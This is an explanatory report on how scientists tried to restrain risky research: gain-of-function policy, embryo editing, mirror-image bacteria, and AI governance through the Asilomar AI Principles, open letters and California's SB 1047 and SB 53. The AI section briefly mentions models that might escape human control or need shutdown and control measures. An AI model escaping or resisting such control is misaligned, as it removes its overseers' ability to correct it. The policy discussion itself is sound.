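Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to publish their guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that flagged projects would stay paused until both were in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers with entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to watch for guidance. By then, some of the projects halted in 2025 had waited more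 than a year for a definition that would decide their future.

Congress may yet replace the policy with a law. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky sponsored, would create a permanent board with the power to block federal funding for risky research. Paul's office said that it had consulted dozens of scientists on an earlier version. Nickels told Undark that they included him and Ebright, whose faction had failed to persuade the biosecurity board. Nickels regarded the bill as in effect a ban on gain-of-function research. In late 2024 Evans, who ten years earlier had written the first draft of the statement that divided the Cambridge and Scientists for Science camps, suggested that the two join forces to oppose the bill.

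A Senate committee approved the 2025 bill by 11 votes to 2, and the bill was awaiting action by the full Senate, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. Unless the bill passes, a future president can withdraw the 2026 policy as easily as Trump withdrew the one before it.

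## Editing the genes of human embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Most proposals rely on CRISPR, a tool that biologists introduced in 2012 to cut DNA at a chosen point. Doctors already use CRISPR to edit other cells, for instance to treat sickle cell disease, but those patients do not pass the changes to their children.

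Most biologists have agreed since 2015 that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, whereas virologists have never agreed about gain-of-function experiments. At first, biologists relied mainly on a professional norm to prevent such pregnancies. But a single team with access to a fertility clinic can break such a norm, and in 2018 a team started a pregnancy with edited embryos.

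The reasons for waiting are partly technical. CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, and it often edits only some of an embryo's cells. Clinicians can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so a test can miss errors in the rest. Few people need the procedure, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. Scientists therefore gave up little by holding back, and few patients had reason to object.

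### The summit statement of 2015

In March 2015 two groups of scientists called for restraint. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-therapy company, and four colleagues asked scientists not to edit human reproductive cells at all. They feared, among other things, that a public outcry would hold back treatments that edit other cells. In *Science*, a group that included Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, discouraged attempts to make a gene-edited baby but supported laboratory research. David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had helped lead the 1974 halt to gene splicing, also signed. In April researchers in China announced that they had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

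That December the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, and Baltimore chaired the organising committee. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee wrote that "it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing", meaning editing that future generations would inherit, "unless and until" two conditions were met. The first was that "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", with a proper weighing of risks, benefits and alternatives, and the second was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

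The committee did not call for a ban or use the word moratorium. It did not say who would decide when the safety issues were settled, or whose consensus counted. It accepted that each nation could make its own rules, but noted that all nations share the human genome. It also wanted the question revisited regularly. PBS's *Gene editing designer babies would be ‘irresponsible,’ says international scientific committee* (2015) described clinical use as irresponsible until scientists had confirmed that it was safe, but left out the condition about consensus. Healy (2015), in *Global Gene Editing Conference Declines To Ban Eventual Use in Humans*, stressed that the scientists "did not close the door".

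The loose wording probably made it easier for academies in three countries to agree, but it also let an impatient scientist decide that he had met the conditions. In 2017 a committee of the US academies went further, concluding that trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. His team tried to disable a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells, and altered embryos for seven couples, according to BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*. One woman gave birth to edited twin girls in 2018, and another later had an edited child. The parents did not need the procedure to protect their children, because clinics could already separate sperm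 from the virus.

Several American scientists knew of the plan or the pregnancy. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, had learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello objected to the experiment and asked not to hear more, but remained an adviser. Three faculty members at Stanford University, where He had once worked, also had contact with him about his plans. A university review cleared them of misconduct and found that they had expressed serious concerns to him. All four scientists told He they disapproved, as the norm required, but no published account shows that any of them alerted the Chinese authorities.

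In November 2018, after the twins' birth, the team entered the trial in a Chinese registry and cited approval from a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee. The hospital denied approving the trial, and the university said it had known nothing about it. He Jiankui and two collaborators had forged ethics documents, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*.

The news broke two days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter condemning the experiment. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the summit's organisers called the claim "deeply disturbing" and repeated that clinical use would be irresponsible, but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

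In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. The charge was illegal medical practice, because Chinese criminal law did not yet mention edited embryos. Government guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting them but carried no criminal penalty.

Nobody has announced another such birth. He Jiankui's prison sentence and disgrace probably deterred some people, but so did the technique's faults and the shortage of patients who needed it. Someone could also have succeeded in secret. The first births became public partly because He wanted credit for them.

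### A moratorium or technical standards

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and the American geneticist Eric Lander, proposed a moratorium in *Nature*. They asked governments to promise voluntarily not to approve any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other nations and found broad agreement at home. The moratorium would not cover laboratory research or the treatment of other cells.

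Baltimore and Doudna did not join the call for a moratorium. Doudna preferred strict regulation, arguing that an indefinite moratorium would offer no route to responsible use. Both camps opposed starting any pregnancy with an edited embryo for the time being. They disagreed over whether experts could settle the matter by writing safety standards, or whether governments first had to commit to a moratorium and consult the public on what the technology should be used for.

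Supporters of a moratorium also wanted different things. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, backed Lander's proposal hoping it would lead to a permanent ban. But according to the group's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, Lander stressed that the moratorium was not the goal. Their alliance would have been hard to hold together once the pause expired.

The academies chose to set standards, and in 2020 an international commission they had set up recommended limiting any first uses to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with few or no other ways of having a healthy, genetically related child. The commission also found it "difficult to envision" a method of confirming before pregnancy that every cell in an embryo was correct, which suggested a long wait.

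The World Health Organization (WHO) formed its own expert committee after the He scandal. In 2019 the committee advised that clinical use was "irresponsible at this time", and the WHO accepted that advice, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*. Margaret Hamburg, one of the committee's chairs, told reporters that a vague moratorium was not the answer. In its final reports in 2021, the committee recommended an international registry of research and a way to report illegal, unregistered or unethical work, though the WHO can only advise governments. He's confidants might have used such a reporting system if it had existed.

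### Rules with legal force

The Guardian (2026) counted 70 countries with laws against heritable editing and none that allow it. The most important legal rules came about in different ways.

| Rule | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty | Opened for signature in 1997 | Countries that ratify it must forbid deliberate changes to the genes of future generations |
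| US budget clause | First adopted in 2015, renewed every year | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot consider clinical trials of edited embryos |
| Chinese criminal law | March 2021 | Implanting an edited embryo can bring up to seven years in prison |

The treaty is older than CRISPR editing, so the calls of 2015 could not have influenced it. Many national bans are also older than CRISPR editing and reflect long-standing objections to engineering human beings.

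The American clause covers research in which someone has "intentionally created or modified" an embryo to carry a heritable change. A company must apply to the FDA before it tests a treatment on people. The clause forbids the agency to spend money on receiving an application for such research, so the application can never take effect. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the House of Representatives introduced the bill containing the clause on 17 June 2015, two months after the Chinese announcement. The Washington summit came six months later, so it cannot have prompted the clause, though the scientists' calls that March may have helped. The same bill would have put religious experts on a committee to review a report on embryos with DNA from three people, so its sponsors had wider objections to altering embryos.

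Congress went further than many scientists wanted, because the clause also blocks clinical trials of that three-person technique. When a House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, the full committee restored it within weeks. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the House again passed a spending bill containing the clause. The clause expires with each year's spending law, so its opponents need only persuade Congress to leave it out once.

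China's criminal provision is the clearest result of the He case. Chinese scientists and ethicists had condemned the experiment and asked for stronger rules, but the government would probably have acted without their advice, because the case had embarrassed it internationally and it had found that its existing law didn't fit the case well.

The gene-splicing rules were effective in the United States because labs had to follow them to receive federal grants. The government cannot enforce safety rules on embryo editing this way, since a 1996 law bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Universities usually put such work through ethical review anyway, though no law requires it when the money is private.

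Scientific institutions have more direct control through patents. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses several CRISPR technologies, including newer versions that change DNA without cutting both strands. It told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A start-up that wanted to use these tools for that purpose would need different terms or have to work where the patents do not apply.

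### The ten-year call and the start-ups

On 27 May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group with more than 400 members, asked for a ten-year worldwide moratorium, a longer pause than Lander's group had suggested. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists their proposals for enforcing it, including stronger laws, denying money and academic rewards to researchers who do unsanctioned work, and restricting their access to equipment and materials.

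Many of the members make or study treatments for other cells, so the halt would barely affect their work and would protect their field from another scandal. Lanphier chaired the Alliance when he made the same argument in 2015. The members' interest helps explain why an industry group asked for a ban, though it does not make them wrong about safety. The call had no legal force.

Companies soon moved in the other direction. In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, announced a New York start-up called Manhattan Project. NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* described it as the first company to say publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started Origin Genomics. She has promised to work only in the United States, under independent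 ethics oversight.

A second company, Preventive, raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s Plausible Path to the Designer Baby Business* lists among its backers Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was working towards a first baby and might experiment abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The company replied that it was doing only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. A third start-up, Bootstrap Bio, advertises the prospect of choosing genes for height and intelligence, but many genes influence such traits and experts doubt that editing would work.

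Some people involved come from the scientific community that set the norm. Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, studied under Doudna, and its advisers include one of the inventors of the newer editing tools. Another adviser, the fertility specialist Paula Amato of Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that some people in these companies were naive about what could go wrong. In June 2025 she estimated that the technology would be ready for patients in three to five years. At a meeting that month, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, said that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within one to two years. The three organisations, however, thought the safety research alone would take much more than a decade.

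Berry also accepted that heritable editing would prevent very few diseases but, unlike most scientists, argued that its only real use was enhancement. If demand comes from parents who want taller or cleverer children, the small number of patients no longer makes the norm against it easy to keep.

### The Columbia embryos

In 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA and cuts only one strand. The team did not intend to start any pregnancies. The embryos had few unwanted changes, but most were a mixture of differently edited cells. They survived only when the researchers delivered the editing tool as a protein. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, said the team may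 have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited such work in American academic laboratories. She feared the work would lead to enhancement. Egli disagreed, pointing to the toxicity his team had found.

The experiment complied with the 2015 norm. The Washington committee had called for laboratory research on embryos and asked only that nobody use them "to establish a pregnancy". Chinese teams had been base editing embryos since 2017, and researchers in Oregon had edited them too. Komor's agreement was therefore a stricter, unwritten custom that some scientists had never accepted. The commercial interest is newer, with Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, planning to sponsor the team's future research, according to *Precise Gene Editing in Early Human Embryos Reignites the ‘Designer Baby’ Debate* (2026).

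In September Origin Genomics argued that it might be time to reconsider the American ban (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). In August *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) had repeated the industry's case for waiting at least ten years, citing the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. In October the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in the medical journal *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). The FDA clause cannot provide that oversight, because it does not stop a company from taking its embryos to a country with weaker rules.

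## Mirror-image bacteria

A mirror-image bacterium would be a microbe made entirely of mirror images of the molecules living things use. None exists, and most specialists think making one is at least a decade away. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned that such an organism might spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale, and they asked that nobody create one. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

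The scientists who warned about mirror life wanted rules before anyone had the tools to create it. By contrast, many laboratories already had gene-editing tools when He Jiankui edited embryos despite a professional norm against it.

### Why a mirror bacterium might spread

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. According to WHO, the amino acids in natural life are almost exclusively left-handed and the sugars right-handed. Molecules in living things work by fitting together, so an enzyme shaped for one form usually cannot bind the other.

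A cell with every molecule reversed should work normally by itself, because its parts would still fit one another. Its dealings with ordinary life would be different. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, the warning in *Science*, expected several natural defences to fail:

- Immune systems detect bacteria partly through receptors that recognise only one form. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that lets immune cells display pieces of an invader, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies.
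- Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead.
- The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

The main doubt is whether mirror bacteria would find enough to eat, since they could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria live on. The authors replied that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough in the environment and inside animals and plants to sustain them. Sebastian Oehm, one of the authors, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that the bacteria would grow slowly, but their numbers would still rise if little killed them.

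All of this is inferred from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggested that few existing antibiotics would work on one. The claim about immunity is less certain, because glycans, sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from invaders, already occur in both forms in nature.

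### How the researchers changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised the danger in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, but few people pursued it. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. That year the foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million to design and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

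Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological threats, including mirror life. The foundation follows effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money where it will do the most good. In February 2022, Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman asked next.

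Over the next two years Relman, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and a growing group of scientists asked specialists to prove the fear wrong. The group included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first assumed that the body could make antibodies against any shape. He then realized that the steps before the body makes antibodies might fail, because the cells that detect invaders depend on chirality.

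The agreement is more credible because most of the 38 started out sceptical and some gave up their own research goals. But the foundation that paid for Esvelt's early work later helped fund the campaign, so an outside check matters. In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### What the 38 asked for

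The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They worked in countries that included Brazil, China, India and the United States. One author, Thomas Inglesby, had worked with Marc Lipsitch ten years earlier to estimate the risk of the flu experiments. The group published a 299-page technical report alongside the article.

They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They wanted authorities not to permit research with that goal and funders to announce that they would not pay for it. They also asked for steps to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and for governments to consider monitoring sales of some ingredients. They did not ask for new limits on most research into synthetic cells or on individual mirror molecules, which drug developers value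 because the body breaks them down slowly.

In 1975 the biologists at Asilomar agreed to resume gene splicing with weakened bacteria in secure laboratories. Adamala and colleagues rejected that kind of compromise for mirror life. They argued that accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone could fairly easily remove its weaknesses. They asked for a complete halt because, by this argument, no level of containment would be enough.

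### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, participants drafted an appeal not to create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. A new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, organised further discussions, including a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. The workshop's proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), list a leading sceptic, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas, among the closing speakers.

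Some institutions responded more firmly than others. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders said they would not support work towards a mirror organism. UKRI, the British government's research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define "red lines". None of these statements had legal force. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. The scientists planned to continue the discussion in Singapore that autumn.

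The public hardly noticed. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. At a large synthetic biology event in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at the only session on mirror life had heard little or nothing about it.

### The American funding ban

The policy that ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The first of the policy's seven banned outcomes is making a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". The policy does not define mirror organisms or explain why it includes them.

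The ban applies to research that seeks to create a mirror organism or has a substantial risk of doing so. It does not mention complete sets of mirror-image genes and proteins, which the 38 scientists also wanted to prevent anyone from creating. Work on such components might still need review by the new independent board if it "could potentially" lead to an organism. But U.S. Government guidance on "potential" excludes results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, so a laboratory could argue that its component was still too far from a living cell to need review.

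The rule largely does not cover privately funded research. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and it has left privately funded work to a group of officials from several agencies. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report each year any dangerous projects that others fund, but the government only encourages it to stop them. The ban also does not bind foreign laboratories that take no American money. China's main science foundation and the European Commission have both supported mirror biology, and RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention requires working with China and other scientific powers, not only allies.

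Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, thinks a halt needs "something with teeth" and that journals, like funders, could help enforce one by refusing to publish the work. The American policy only suggests that editors consider reviewing risky papers more strictly. Lentzos also doubts that researchers always respect a pause. She noticed a burst of papers when NIH lifted its gain-of-function pause in 2017, as if work had continued. But that pause allowed exemptions and only asked existing grant holders to stop, so the papers are not proof that anyone broke it.

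No published document shows who proposed the footnote. Relman briefed officials at the White House and the National Security Agency, and his colleagues met NIH and the National Science Foundation, but those briefings began under the previous administration. Access alone is weak evidence of influence, and the history of the wording is stronger. The government's 2012 list of dangerous experiments did not mention mirror organisms, and in 2019 a federal agency was funding work towards them. The change between then and the footnote was the scientists' analysis. No accident, public alarm or industry campaign offers another explanation.

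The scientists' campaign therefore very probably put mirror organisms on the list, but the ban itself came out of the politics of COVID-19. Without those politics, the scientists might have got only a review requirement or a statement from NIH. The ban also had little research to stop, at least at first. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had already halted.

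### Dissent and the mirror ribosome

Some researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. Ellington argues that a mirror bacterium would face fierce competition from natural organisms and could not eat what they eat. He told Ornes that as a danger to humanity it was "about position 382 on my list". Alexander Titus, a member of a US national commission on biotechnology, worries that hypothetical threats distract from measurable ones and that biosecurity specialists will lose credibility by raising false alarms. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously tried to refute the central claim, and that the open question is which kind of mirror bacterium would be worst.

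Present evidence cannot settle the disagreement, but laboratory tests could narrow it. Fady has proposed testing whether immune systems detect mirror molecules as they would appear on a bacterium, which would not require making a mirror organism. Ellington's point about competition is a good reason to doubt the worst forecasts, but a weaker reason to build the organism, since he does not claim to know that it would be harmless.

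Scientists disagree more sharply about the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror-image ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs more efficiently than chemists can, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Adamala would stop there. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome. He considers it clearly different from a living mirror organism, which he says is far beyond present science. Glass told Zadeh that if Zhu succeeded, the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years for a mirror cell would no longer hold. Fady could accept mirror ribosomes if researchers never put them into a cell, but someone would have to enforce that condition.

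| Kind of work | Position of the 2024 warning | US policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a mirror organism | Nobody should do it | No federal money |
| Making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Governments should act to prevent it | No mention; some projects may need review |
| Making a mirror ribosome | No specific recommendation; authors such as Adamala oppose it | No mention; some projects may need review |
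| Making individual mirror molecules | No new restrictions | No mention |

### Why most scientists agreed

The scientists who renounced mirror bacteria gave up little. Researchers had first wanted the bacteria partly to manufacture mirror molecules, but Szostak said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that chemists could now make the molecules without them. The other attraction, he said, was "just that it's a challenge". No company was selling a product made with mirror bacteria, and no patients were waiting for one. Few researchers had a stake in the project, whereas many virologists depended on grants that a gain-of-function ban could threaten. The 38 scientists also avoided a fight with drug developers by exempting individual mirror molecules.

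It also helped that the warning came early. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University and a co-author, told Science Friday that he wanted to discuss the subject before anyone was organised enough for a serious attempt. Nobody had to close a laboratory in the middle of an experiment, and no government feared that a rival was about to succeed. The physicists of 1939 had neither advantage. But officials can put off acting on an early warning. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that policymakers and scientists often thought self-regulation would be enough until her team took them through scenarios of how it might fail.

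The dispute over ribosomes supports this explanation, since scientists stop agreeing at the point where a halt would make someone lose a useful tool and years of work. Critics quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, were harsher and suspected scientists of renouncing something hypothetical to avoid the harder question of gain-of-function research. That charge does not fit Inglesby, who had publicly argued that the flu experiments were dangerous, but it is a fair reason not to treat this agreement as a sign that biologists will give up work they value.

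Mirror bacteria may also be possible sooner than the campaign assumed. The 10-to-30-year estimate dates from the 2024 report and depends partly on how soon biologists can build an ordinary cell from scratch. Tangermann's *Scientists Build Fully Synthetic Life Form That Can Eat and Reproduce* reported in July 2026 that a team had made a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and replicates. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, expects mirror organisms in about five years.

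## AI researchers as public advisers

Unlike mirror bacteria, artificial intelligence was already a large industry when some of its researchers began to warn publicly that it might escape human control. University researchers could not halt companies' work, so they relied on their authority as experts. Since 2017 they have drafted principles, signed open letters and advised governments. The principles and letters were not binding, but researchers on official drafting bodies helped write rules that apply in California and the European Union.

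### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for gene splicing in 1975. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director took part, counted 150 participants. They included Elon Musk, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, as well as economists, lawyers and philosophers.

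Before the meeting, the organisers compiled a list of views on managing AI and surveyed the participants about it. Small groups revised the list at the meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Under these principles, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, people should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, and systems that improve themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The document doesn't specify the measures or who would impose them, whereas the biologists of 1975 had matched precautions to each kind of experiment and had a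 funder willing to enforce them.

Even this general wording left some signers uneasy. Dan Weld of the University of Washington thought one principle implied that AI would soon surpass human intelligence. He considered that a distraction from job losses and the possible use of AI by terrorists.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argued that the name Asilomar evoked a reputation for responsible self-regulation and the assumption that the people who build a technology should set the terms of debate about it. They accused the organisers of promoting longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to people in the distant future, and of strengthening the industry's control over AI policy. They also noted that prominent critics of AI companies, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended nor signed.

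The charge about longtermism is overstated, since most of the principles cover issues such as privacy, legal responsibility and autonomous weapons. The charge about industry is stronger, because publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, while several of the best-known guests in 2017 had money in AI. Blue and Hogan point out that organisers of the 1975 conference met again in 2000 and concluded that their model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest.

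### The open letters

In an open letter published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI developer to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

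No leading company paused. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Paul Berg's request had stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 because the people who signed it and their colleagues ran the laboratories. Most signers of the 2023 letter did not train large models, and a pause would have delayed the main product of the companies that did. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues objected that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and distracted from companies' responsibility for present harms.

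In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Four founders of the AI company Anthropic also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The statement proposed no specific rules, so company leaders could sign it without promising anything.

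Governments became much more active in 2023. In July, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report on the training and testing of the largest models, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

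The British government announced that summit eight days after the extinction statement, and the summit's emphasis on catastrophe matches what the signers wanted. But White House officials had met company leaders before the statement came out, and the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would probably have led governments to act anyway. More likely, the letters made extinction and loss of control respectable subjects for officials to discuss.

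In autumn 2025 a letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed within weeks, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety, and the total later passed 106,000. A poll published with the letter found that about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until it is proven safe.

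Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected that the letter did not explain how to carry out such a ban. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of agreement can motivate people to work out the details. No government has imposed the ban. The 2015 statement on editing human embryos set similar conditions and also lacked a way to apply them, because nobody had the job of deciding when scientists and the public agreed.

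### California

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and pay for yearly outside audits. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

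Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Other leading researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Andrew Ng, opposed it, as did large technology companies. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that its rules applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress from California had made a similar argument. The disagreement among researchers made the veto easier to defend, though the industry's opposition alone might have led Newsom to veto the bill.

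On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to advise him on rules for the most capable models: Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill, but it rejected the idea of waiting for harm to happen, citing tobacco and fossil-fuel companies that had kept what they knew from the public.

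Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he expanded it to follow the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | What the governor's experts recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Disclosure of training data, safety and security practices, testing and effects on society | Large developers publish a safety framework; all covered developers publish a report with each new model; no duty to disclose training data |
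| Outside evaluation | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith | No audits; large developers state how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incidents | A government reporting system, compulsory for developers | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection that might extend beyond employees to contractors | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
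| Who is covered | Computing power combined with other measures, which officials keep up to date | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |

The order of events is good evidence that the experts had influence. Wiener rewrote SB 53 after they reported, and the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed the new bill. The experts had less influence on the costly provisions. Legislators removed an audit requirement from a draft of SB 53, and the law omits SB 1047's liability for disasters. It also defines critical incidents narrowly, so a developer that loses control of a model must report this as a critical incident only if someone dies or is hurt. Companies gave up much less under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

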